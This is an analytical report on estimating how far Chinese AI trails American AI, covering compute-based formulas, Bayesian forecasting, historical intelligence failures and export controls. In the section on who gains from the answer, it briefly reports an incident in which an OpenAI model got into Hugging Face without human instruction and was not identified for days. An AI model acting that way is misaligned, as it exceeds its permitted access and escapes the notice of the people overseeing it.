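The figure for V3.2 comes from Epoch AI's index, on which the model scored 144.6, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed in mid-April. Recorded Future had also written that the lag was shortening, but it wrote this soon after an unusually good moment for China. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release in January 2025, so the forecasters were extending the trend from its best point.

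### Bottlenecks and double counting

Recorded Future didn't add up numerical scores, but counting pillars has the same weakness as adding scores. The table gives three scores for a hypothetical rival with 1.2 times the leader's talent and a tenth of its compute: the average of the two inputs, the square root of their product, and the smaller of the two. The leader scores 1 on all three.

| Rule | Rival today | If its talent doubles | If its compute doubles |
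|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.65 | 1.25 | 0.70 |
| Square root of the product | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Smaller input | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Under the average, the rival overtakes the leader by training more researchers, even though those researchers would have almost no computing power for their experiments. Only the other two rules make sense when one input is the bottleneck. The last rule is too strict for AI because talent can replace some compute, as DeepSeek's engineers showed by getting good results from relatively few chips.

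The other mistake is to count one cause several times. In Recorded Future's report, DeepSeek appears under model performance (R1's ratings), adoption (at least 72 local governments were using its models) and talent (more than half of its researchers had only ever worked or studied in China). All three pieces of evidence for China's strength in AI depend on R1's success. If R1 had flopped, far fewer local governments would have used DeepSeek's models, and few people would have looked into its researchers' backgrounds. An analyst can test for this by asking whether a different outcome for one event would have changed several scores.

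Weights also go out of date. *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) argues that nobody has found a universal measure of national power because power depends on the contest and because big innovations change how much each ingredient matters. In 1938 Japan had about half of America's population and a tenth of its economic output, yet it built a navy that could challenge the American one, which a scorecard weighted by economic output would have missed.

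### Converting compute into months

A causal model says how the inputs produce the result. The simplest one for AI assumes that bigger training runs make better models, and asks how long ago the leader's runs were as big as the rival's are now. If the leader's largest runs grow by a factor g each year and the rival has 1/R of the leader's compute, then

delay in years = ln R / ln g

In February, MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) still used the familiar shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China. These shares give R = 5. With g = 4, the delay is 1.61 / 1.39 = 1.16 years, or about 14 months.

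The current value of g is higher. In November, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) put the growth of frontier language models' training compute at five times a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90% range of four to six. With R = 5 and g = 5 the delay is exactly one year. Choosing R matters more:

| What R compares | R | Delay if g = 4 | g = 5 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, 2025 | 5 | 14 months | 12 | 11 |
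| All AI chips, October 2026 | 7.2 | 17 months | 15 | 13 |
| Largest single sites (Colossus 2 and Horinger) | 18.5 | 25 months | 22 | 20 |

The last row uses Epoch's November figure of 1.5 million H100e for Colossus 2.

All of these delays are much longer than the measured capability gap, which averaged seven months on Epoch's index from 2023 to 2025 and which CAISI put at eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For example, Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 by March 2023. Judged by training compute, Kimi was more than 32 months behind. But it scored 145 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4, and American models had first reached 145 only about seven months earlier.

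### Why the measured gap is shorter

Better methods explain most of this. Moonshot trained its model with the methods of 2025, many of them published, while OpenAI had only the methods of 2022 for GPT-4. The formula can include this. Let a be the factor by which better methods stretch each unit of compute every year, and m the number of years by which the rival's methods trail the leader's. Then

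delay in years = (ln R + m ln a) / (ln g + ln a)

Parshall estimates that methods currently improve threefold each year, so a = 3. If Chinese laboratories learn new methods immediately (m = 0), then with R = 5 and g = 5 the delay falls from 12 months to 7.1. If their methods are six months old, the delay is 9.6 months. The original formula is the special case in which the rival's methods lag by as many months as its compute, which is unrealistic when so many researchers publish their work.

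Talent multiplies compute instead of adding to it. A method that halves the chips needed for a result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so it helps a laboratory with many chips more than one with few.

The 7.1-month estimate is very close to Epoch's seven-month average, but this is partly luck, since nobody knows the value of *a* precisely. With the newer R of 7.2, the formula gives 8.7 months, while scaling01 measured about five for Kimi K3. To reach five months, the Chinese laboratories would need 2.3 times as much effective compute as the chip count implies, and the extra could come from several sources.

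Distillation, for example, gives a laboratory the benefit of compute that somebody else paid for. The analyst scaling01 noticed that since about August to October 2025, Chinese laboratories' scores on Artificial Analysis's index had risen faster than American ones, despite fewer chips, and suggested distillation as a possible reason. The difference could also arise because followers can see which directions worked, or because the comparison picked out the two fastest-rising Chinese companies. The newsletter Interconnects calls Chinese models strong but presumes that their developers aim slightly more at benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

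Release timing can also make the measured gap smaller than the real one. According to scaling01, American companies' longer safety testing could add about a month to the real gap, and in July they seemed to be holding back their most capable models. If so, this explains part of the missing factor of 2.3, because the tests cover only released models, while the formula estimates what laboratories can build.

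R should compare the chips behind the best models rather than national totals, so how each side divides its compute also matters. Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which is more than the middle estimate for all of China. But scaling01 found Google's models already behind the best Chinese ones on Artificial Analysis's index. Google uses many of those chips for other products and rents some out. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, even OpenAI used only about half of its 2025 compute for research and training, and the rest to serve customers. If a Chinese laboratory put three-quarters of its chips into research, compared with OpenAI's half, an R of 5 would fall to 3.3.

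A fall in g could mislead readers by making the rival look further behind even though its share of the chips hasn't changed. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. Run length has been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, so without that growth g would drop from 5 to about 3.6. The simple formula would then convert the same R = 5 into a lag of 15 months instead of 12, because the leader would take longer to increase its training compute fivefold.

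### Updating on explicit hypotheses

Bayesian updating can use evidence that doesn't fit into a compute formula, such as a passport rule or a speech. It is the same method that turned the high-voltage line and the failed search into probabilities. With several hypotheses, the analyst multiplies each one's starting probability by the likelihood of seeing each piece of evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

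Bayesian reasoning helps most after a dramatic release. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the model-ranking site Arena, used to put Chinese open models six to nine months behind, but after Kimi K3 he changed that to two or three, according to 观察者网's *中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026). In the same week, an unnamed Anthropic executive put the company's lead at six to 12 months. A Bayesian would ask how often a country five months behind would produce a launch like K3's. It would probably do so fairly often, because a follower's gap is smallest on the day it releases something, and a model that is behind overall can still win at web design. The launch therefore justified lowering the estimate, but by less than Stoica did.

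### A complete assessment

The question needs a date and a measure. For example, when the best general-purpose model that a Chinese company releases between January and June 2027 comes out, how long will it have been since an American model first matched or exceeded its score on Epoch's index?

In past tests, the gap ranged from four to 14 months up to 2025 and averaged four months for open models in early 2026. Based on these results, a reasonable starting estimate is a 20% chance that the gap is under three months, a 60% chance that it is three to eight months, and a 20% chance that it is more than eight. The likelihoods below are illustrative judgements, because no data set exists for them.

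| | Under 3 months | 3 to 8 months | Over 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Talent: a large home-trained workforce, with DeepSeek's core team apparently intact | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Compute: China's share of the world total probably fell in 2026 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Intentions: Beijing limits Nvidia imports and hasn't pooled chips for one laboratory | 45% | 50% | 55% |
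| **Resulting probability** | **13%** | **64%** | **23%** |

Multiplying the first column gives 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.0216. The other two columns give 0.105 and 0.0385. The three products add up to 0.1651, and 0.0216 is 13% of that total.

The likelihoods for intentions are deliberately close together because the import limits hold China back mainly by leaving it with fewer chips, which the compute row already counts. The likelihoods for intentions therefore reflect only the chance that Beijing could have pooled the chips it has and chose not to. Taken alone, the import limits would be stronger evidence of a long gap, with likelihoods of perhaps 30%, 50% and 70%. An analyst who counted the limits in full would get final probabilities of 9%, 62% and 29%.

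The starting probabilities matter more. Someone as impressed by Kimi K3 as Stoica might begin with 40%, 50% and 10%, and would end with 29%, 58% and 13%. A pessimist about China who began with 10%, 50% and 40% would end with 6%, 50% and 44%. The middle answer is still the most probable for both, but for the pessimist it drops from "likely" to "roughly even chance". An official should see that spread as well as the main result.

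The written judgement could then read:

China's best general-purpose model released between January and June 2027 is likely to trail the American frontier by three to eight months when it comes out, as measured on Epoch AI's index. We give this a probability of about 64%, a longer gap 23% and a shorter one 13%. Our confidence is moderate. Independent tests are a good starting point, but our estimate of China's compute is uncertain by a factor of more than two, and we don't know how much Chinese developers depend on American models. We assume that American companies keep releasing their best models at about the present pace, that American chip rules stay roughly as they are, and that Chinese laboratories can still learn from American models' outputs (distillation). We would expect a shorter gap if Beijing gave one laboratory its first ultra-large cluster or lifted its limits on Nvidia chips,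 and a longer one if Chinese progress slowed after American companies blocked distillation, if Malaysia cut off rented chips, or if much of DeepSeek's core team left the field.

The analyst can work out in advance how far such news should move the estimate. Suppose one laboratory gets the first ultra-large cluster, and that this is four times as likely if the gap is heading below three months as it is if not. The estimate would then rise from 13% to 38%. Whether 38% would justify a new control depends on the downsides of acting and of waiting, which the analyst's numbers don't include.

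### Dating and scoring forecasts

Analysts can learn from a forecast only if it could turn out wrong. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American-dominated frontier on "a major leaderboard", and gives LMArena and Artificial Analysis as examples. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding tests, but the model came third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Whether the prediction came true therefore depends on which leaderboard is used.

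A usable forecast specifies the index, the version of the model, the date on which the count of days ends and what happens if the index changes. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the model had reached that level "within 93 days". By Raschka's count, 29 of those days came after the weights were released.

The Brier score is a common way to score a probability forecast. For each possible outcome, the scorer subtracts what happened (1 or 0) from the stated probability and squares the difference, then adds up the squares. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. The assessment above would score 0.20 if the gap turned out to be three to eight months, 1.02 if it was longer and 1.22 if it was shorter. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave each outcome a one-third chance would always score 0.67. An agency needs dozens of such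 forecasts to distinguish skill from luck, because an outcome correctly given a 64% chance should still fail to occur about a third of the time. It should also compare the forecasts' scores with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that the next gap will equal the last one.

The next model release is the quickest test. Before Epoch had data on Kimi K3, the analyst scaling01 collected guesses at the model's score on Epoch's index. scaling01 guessed 156–157, another commentator 157–158 and readers 158–159, while a formula based on Artificial Analysis's index gave 158.3. The preliminary score was 155.5. Every guess was too high by up to three and a half points, or three months of progress at the recent rate. Averaging them wouldn't have helped much, since everyone had seen the same impressive launch.

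The forecast by scaling01 that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview within 11 months is still open. Its central date is 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. But the trend for Moonshot alone gave 23 December 2026. The two forecasts conflict, because China reaches the score as soon as one Chinese company does, so a scorer has to decide beforehand which forecast counts. The 90% range is also too narrow because it treats Mythos Preview's score as known, although scaling01 put it anywhere from 158 to 166. Moonshot would need about seven months to gain those eight points.

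### When AI speeds up the research

All of these methods assume that past relations between inputs and results will hold, and one of those relations has already broken down. Scores on Epoch AI's index began rising by 14 points a year only with the first reasoning models, while Epoch AI found a rise of just six points a year for non-reasoning models. An analyst who had extended the older trend for two years would have expected a gain of 12 points, but the actual gain would have been 28.

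AI that does AI research could cause a bigger change in how talent and compute combine. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 on a test of writing kernels, the low-level code that makes experiments run faster on AI chips, so Chinese laboratories may already be getting some of this help. If AI systems take over more of the work, compute will start to replace talent, because the number of AI workers depends on the supply of chips. A chip shortage will then reduce both the computing power available for experiments and the workforce that runs them.

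A gap measured in months can understate how fast the leader is pulling away. In the earlier case, the rival has a fifth of the leader's compute, equally good methods and a delay of 7.1 months. The leader might then use an unreleased model to speed up its research, so that its methods improve ninefold in a year while the rival's still improve threefold. After that year the delay would be only 8.5 months, but the leader's effective compute would have gone from five times the rival's to 15 times. An assessor who expects this kind of acceleration should therefore report the gap in effective compute as well as in months, and set forecasts to expire after a few months.

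The first sign would probably be one company's trend diverging from the others. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year on Epoch's index and OpenAI 14. Without the estimated score for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's figure drops to 18, so much of the difference came from one model that outsiders couldn't test.

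## How assessments go wrong, and how to check them

American analysts estimating the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb also worked from inputs and a past growth trend, because they could see almost nothing of the project itself. The date they judged most probable was nearly four years too late. Later estimates of Soviet missiles and Iraqi weapons were too high, so analysts assessing Chinese AI can't safely default to either a high or a low estimate.

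### The Soviet bomb, 1949

In October 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates, soon to be the CIA's analytical arm, expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that mid-1950 was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable date. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, found the same projection in a report dated 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets tested their first bomb.

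The main error was underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. The Soviets had been mining new deposits in the Urals since 1946, but prewar geological surveys had suggested that they had little good ore, Britain and America had bought up most of the foreign supply, and analysts assumed that Western export controls were keeping out the necessary equipment. Analysts held to this view even when a source inside a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, compared with 3 to 5 tons a year in the whole United States. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and 30 tons was enough to produce perhaps 60 tons of uranium metal. A CIA report of June 1947 noted that the calcium pointed to two large reactors, but dismissed the idea because known Soviet ore couldn't supply them.

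The analysts also based their estimate on the timetable of the American project, a form of mirror-imaging. But the Soviets knew for certain that a bomb could work, and their spies in the American programme saved them a year or two, according to Burr (2009), a historian at the National Security Archive in Washington. Estimating a fixed number of years' delay from China's chip shortage repeats much of this argument, since Chinese developers can use distillation to learn from rival models, much as the Soviets used spies to learn from the American programme.

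The Air Force discovered the test anyway. It had been flying filters over the North Pacific to catch radioactive dust, and after 111 false alerts, the 112th was real. Hillenkoetter then told Congress that his estimate had been off by only "a few months". That is true if the error is measured from mid-1950, the date he had called remotely possible.

### The missile gap, 1957–61

In February 1960, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 launchers for intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), explains that the low figure was based on the output of one missile factory and the high figure on the output of two. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful of their cumbersome first missile and wait for a better one. The agencies didn't know this, and they reasonably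 expected the first missile to be deployed because the Soviets kept testing it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had also boasted in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing these missiles, and a CIA paper that June accepted the boast as fact.

Photographs settled the matter. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights, according to Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel working for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The agencies still had to prove a negative, and the value of finding nothing depended on how much ground they had covered. In September the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the current figure to between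 10 and 25.

| Soviet launchers | Forecast of February 1960 | Air Force view, 1960 | Estimate of September 1961 | Air Force view, 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (in September) | about 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | no figure | about 100 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | about 250 | 91 |

The revised forecast for 1963 was right. The Air Force had access to the same new evidence, but its forecast was still almost three times the actual figure.

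### Iraq's weapons, 2002

The National Intelligence Estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpile of biological weapons, no substantial stockpile of chemical weapons and no attempt to restart the nuclear programme after 1991.

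The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* traces how this happened. The starting hypothesis was sensible, because Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors. The agencies had also badly underestimated Iraq before. In November 1990 they thought it unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that its programme was much further along. Over the next decade the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption". Analysts began to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons, and some took contrary evidence as a sign of better concealment.

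Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, so nothing Iraq could say or do would have counted against the theory. The evidence that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories was worse, since nearly all of it came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

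Sources disagree about whether politicians distorted the estimate. The commission found no evidence of political pressure. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) judged that the sharp change between earlier assessments and the 2002 estimate suggests such influence without proving it. It is clearer that officials dropped the estimate's caveats and probabilities when they later spoke in public (Carnegie Endowment, 2004).

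### DeepSeek, 2025

The DeepSeek case is harder to judge because neither an official forecast from before R1's release nor an official inquiry appears to be public. In one private forecast, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had chaired a congressional commission on AI, said in May 2024 that America was two or three years ahead of China. In January 2025, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, only four months after OpenAI had shown a preview of o1.

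Much of the warning was public. DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online in November 2024, and in December it published V3, the model underneath R1, with a detailed technical report. The most likely error was that too few people took a small Chinese company's publications seriously, perhaps because they expected the chip controls to hold it back, but without an inquiry this is a guess.

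It is also unclear who was surprised by DeepSeek. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, shocked the American public in 1957, but *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, by Ryan and Keeley, shows that the agencies had expected a Soviet satellite in orbit by the end of that year. Some office in Washington may likewise have followed DeepSeek closely and failed to get anyone's attention. The remedy depends on whether the agencies had too few analysts or their reports had too few readers, so an inquiry should start by collecting what each agency had written by December 2024.

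The surprise then led to a mistake in the opposite direction. DeepSeek's report put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many commentators treated the figure as the full cost of catching up with OpenAI. An assessor who had just been surprised would have found it hard to reject that claim, much like the Iraq analysts after 1991.

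### Flyorov's silence, and where the old cases mislead

The physicist Georgy Flyorov got a better result from far less information. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. Two years later, as a young officer in the Soviet air force, he searched Western journals for responses and found neither those nor any other new work on fission. He concluded that the Allies had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin.

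His inference was strong because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, and physicists had no ordinary reason to drop it all at once. American analysts met a similar silence from Soviet physicists after the war, and had to rely on what they knew of Soviet science from before the silence. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, two researchers at the RAND Corporation later worked out, mostly from old Russian scientific periodicals, that the Soviets had started atomic work at about the same time as the Americans.

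AI companies often withhold research for commercial reasons. In 2023 OpenAI published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, and cited competition as one reason. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov correctly inferred that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. A Chinese analyst who similarly inferred a weapons programme from OpenAI's silence would have been wrong.

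Most AI work is commercial, which also helps the assessor. Companies have to sell their models, so outsiders can test them. The CIA had no such access to Soviet missiles. Many Chinese developers also publish their methods. The main risk is therefore that analysts will read the wrong things, or trust a secret report over a public one because it is secret, rather than that they will have nothing to read.

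In other ways, AI is harder to assess. A training run doesn't release radioactive dust that analysts can detect, as a nuclear test can. Analysts settled the missile argument by counting launchers in photographs, but no photograph could settle how capable a model is. The missile error also took about four years to correct, and an AI estimate corrected that slowly would describe models that nobody used any more.

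### Who gains from the answer

The Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and stood to get much of the money for an American response. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for the same budget, gave the lowest. In the 1960 estimate, they expected about 50 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, while the Air Force expected 200. The Army and Navy had an interest in a low number, and their estimate was closer to the truth, though still far too high.

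In AI the interests are more complicated, because one company can gain from both answers. An American developer that wants lighter regulation or government contracts benefits if Congress thinks China is close behind, but it also wants investors to think its lead is large. Nvidia gains from the view that export controls merely help Huawei, while the officials who wrote the controls gain from evidence that China is falling behind. A Chinese company wants customers to see high scores, but may want Washington to think it is struggling. Comparing what one organisation tells different audiences takes an hour and is often revealing.

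A different problem is that analysts who see only public models can misjudge both American and Chinese capabilities. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes the senator's August 2026 letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about federal oversight of unreleased American models. In one of the incidents behind the letter, an OpenAI model got into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without human instruction, and it took several days for anyone to identify the model as responsible. A government that knows little about its own companies' best models can't tell how far ahead of China's they are, even if it has good intelligence on China.

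A rival can also plant false evidence. Khrushchev wanted to look stronger than he was, and Stalin had wanted to look weaker, so an analyst can't correct for deception by always adjusting estimates in the same direction. Public AI research would be easy to contaminate. Counts of Chinese compute, for example, rely partly on tender documents, dealers' advertisements and anonymous interviews, and forging a tender costs very little.

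Repetition makes planted material more convincing. The WMD Commission found that a steady run of reports to the President seemed to confirm one another even when all of them came from one source. It also found that a known fabricator's claims stayed in circulation because the agencies had no common rule for recalling bad reports. Public databases of AI chips and data centres also need a recall rule. If a tender turns out to be forged, the database's maintainers should withdraw the entry and notify anyone who has used it.

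### The CIA's briefings to AI companies

On 8 December 2026 The Washington Post reported that the CIA was passing top-secret intelligence about Chinese AI to leading American developers, to help them stay ahead. Stan (2026) writes in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* that a new CIA unit tells the companies where Beijing is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies Chinese spies are after. Officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company. The Post could not confirm which of them take part or how detailed the briefings are.

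The CIA had long avoided spying on foreign firms for the benefit of American ones. President Obama put the ban in a 2014 order, and President Biden's 2022 order repeated that collecting trade secrets for companies' commercial advantage is not legitimate, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). The CIA declined to say how its briefings to AI companies fit with the ban. There is a Cold War precedent, when the agency gave stolen Soviet weapons plans to defence contractors. Those contractors were building weapons for the government, but the AI companies also sell to the public and compete with American firms that get no briefing. Whether the briefings respect the ban depends largely on whether the CIA tells a company that a Chinese competitor is having trouble with Huawei's chips or hands over the competitor's training method.

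China's Foreign Ministry replied the next day. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2026* (2026), Mao said China was "gravely concerned". She accused American agencies of treating competition as a security issue and of stealing other countries' trade secrets, and said governments should keep AI open rather than seek a monopoly. Mao gave no example of theft, and the Post's account doesn't establish that the briefings include trade secrets.

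Information sharing between AI companies and intelligence agencies could improve the evidence. Engineers who train frontier models can tell the CIA when a supposed Chinese breakthrough makes no technical sense, and companies can report attempts to distill their models, which agencies would otherwise miss.

CIA briefings to AI companies could also weaken the evidence about Chinese AI. Suppose the CIA tells a company that a Chinese laboratory is six months behind, an executive repeats the figure to a Senate committee, and an analyst in another agency cites the testimony. One estimate now appears to have three sources. A reader should therefore ask any of the five named companies whether a claim about China comes from its own tests or from a briefing. Chinese laboratories may also publish less if they expect the CIA to pass on what it learns about them, and their publications are the best evidence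 outsiders have.

The report gives Chinese officials a reason to regard American laboratories as arms of the state, and to spy on them more or offer their own companies similar briefings. Accurate briefings might calm the race if they showed that China was struggling, since American developers often justify their speed by the need to stay ahead. But a programme meant to preserve a lead is unlikely to encourage anyone to slow down.

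### Do exaggerated estimates feed a race?

The main evidence that exaggerated estimates can help to create the threat they describe is the missile gap. Bird and Bird report that after the Soviet successes of 1957, Washington started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By 1961 at the latest, the gap was in America's favour, and Moscow could see a real American build-up. In that year's National Intelligence Estimate, the US agencies predicted that Soviet force goals would increasingly depend on American developments, including the growing number of protected missile sites. With AI, the equivalent would be American companies cutting short their safety tests because of an imaginary Chinese lead, and Beijing concluding that it had to pool its chips after all.

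One reply is that underestimates do more harm, because a government that underrates its rival may discover its mistake too late to respond, while overrating the rival wastes money. Burr notes that having the atomic bomb made Stalin more willing to back North Korea's invasion of the South.

That example also weakens the reply's division, because the underestimate of 1949 fed a race too. The shock contributed to NSC 68, the 1950 report that called for massive military spending. The Soviets had kept their test secret partly to avoid provoking such a response. The overestimate of 2002 helped cause a war, which is a more serious harm than wasted money.

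Even if underestimates do more harm than overestimates, analysts should still report the probability that the evidence supports, because officials can allow for the difference when deciding whether to act. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unnecessary crash programme does 1 unit of harm and failing to answer a real Chinese lead does 5. The programme is worth starting if the probability of such a lead, p, satisfies 5p > 1 − p, which means above about 17%. That threshold already reflects the greater harm of underestimating. If the evidence supports 10% but a cautious analyst reports 20%, the greater harm is counted twice, and the official starts a programme with an expected harm of 0.9 units when the expected harm of waiting was 0.5.

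I therefore find the race argument persuasive about padded estimates, and the reply persuasive about how early governments should prepare. The arithmetic also leaves out the risk of provoking China. If a crash programme makes a Chinese one more likely, its downside is greater than 1 and the threshold should rise.

### Checks for an outside reader

A good assessment names at least one alternative explanation and the evidence that would favour it, but this is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The 1960 missile estimate printed the Air Force's dissent, but for 1962 and 1963 the Air Force's figures were even higher than the main ones, which were already far too high. The Iraq estimate included an alternative view from the State Department's intelligence bureau, but most readers paid more attention to the main text. Readers can also check whether the alternatives include one that would embarrass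 the organisation publishing the assessment. In an American assessment of Chinese AI, such an alternative might be that export controls have made little difference, or that China isn't racing at all.

A second team helps if it has different evidence. In August 1959 the CIA convened the Hyland panel, a group of missile experts mostly from outside the agency. They had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests since their last meeting and learned of only 15, so they rightly concluded that the programme was not a crash effort. But they had as little information on deployment as everyone else, and still thought 400 to 500 missiles possible by late 1962. British intelligence shared the American belief about uranium and forecast a Soviet bomb for January 1951. UN inspectors in Iraq had been inside the buildings they were assessing, and the Carnegie Endowment found that they did better despite limited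 time and resources.

The same test applies to AI. American and British testers who each run a Chinese model on their own cyber tests provide two pieces of evidence, while two think tanks that start from the same indictment and sales data provide little more than one. The timing of a review also matters. The Kerr Group, a team of former senior intelligence officers, reviewed the Iraq estimate for the CIA only after the war had begun.

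Past forecasts should be easy to find, with their original wording and dates. A reader in 1949 who had compared three years of estimates of the Soviet bomb would have seen that the analysts had grown more certain though they had learned little about the project's progress. Readers can also use the record to catch convenient misremembering, such as Hillenkoetter's "few months". A publisher that quietly replaces last year's estimate of the capability gap with this year's deserves less trust than one that keeps its mistaken estimates public.

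Finally, an assessment should state what information was missing and how much it could change the conclusion. In September 1961 the agencies wrote that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where Soviet missiles were most likely, and set the top of their range at 25 launchers to allow for missed sites. The 2002 estimate also warned, "We lack specific information on many key aspects", but didn't show which judgements would lose their support if a single source was lying. A useful statement about Chinese AI would be something like, "We tested no unreleased Chinese models. If developers are holding back models four months ahead of the ones we tested, our estimate of the gap is four months too long."

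## Planning to cut off a rival's access to chips, cloud computing and models

"Export restrictions on adversary systems" can mean two policies. A government can stop its own companies from supplying a rival's AI developers, for example by forbidding Nvidia to sell chips to DeepSeek. Or it can restrict the rival's products, for example by forbidding its own agencies to run DeepSeek's models. The rules below restrict supplies to rivals. The next section covers restrictions on Chinese models and chips, which rest on other laws.

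In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for cutting off a rival's access. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, and its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It also needs a definition that exporters can apply without guessing, agreement from allies who sell the same goods, enough staff, and a way to detect violations. BIS has much of this for chips but almost none of it for the answers that customers in China get from American models.

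### What present law covers

BIS's control list defines restricted chips and servers by measurable properties, mainly processing performance, so a seller can check a data sheet to see whether a product is restricted. BIS can also add a foreign company to its Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to that company. In an emergency, its most useful tool is probably the "is-informed" letter, which it uses to notify a single supplier that it needs a licence for a particular customer or product. The letter takes effect on receipt and needs no new regulation.

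Export controls have had gaps even where the government had clear authority to impose them. Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries could apparently buy Blackwell chips for a year after the Trump administration stopped enforcing Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which had absorbed the older restrictions. Feith told the Senate Banking Committee that a similar gap may let Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan and Samsung's in South Korea. He also described the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation, so listed companies could again buy through unlisted subsidiaries.

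Feith thinks chipmaking equipment may matter even more than chips, because each machine gives China computing power for years. Controls on this equipment work only if allies join them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and the Netherlands has worked with Washington since 2019 to keep these machines out of China. Chinese factories still buy less advanced machines from Dutch and Japanese companies, and from American companies that ship from plants abroad.

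Export controls largely don't cover rented computing power. BIS does not treat cloud services as exports, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and the 2018 act doesn't explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The House bill would add remote access to the act. A Congressional Research Service summary on CongressDocket defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location.

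That definition would include a Canadian student renting a chip in Virginia. But the bill would let BIS extend controls only where use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly, argues *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). If so, a provider could avoid the rule by selling the same computing as a different kind of service.

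The United States has no export control in force specifically for model weights, a model's trained parameters. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included one, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It made exceptions for companies from close allies and did not cover open-weight models. The administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

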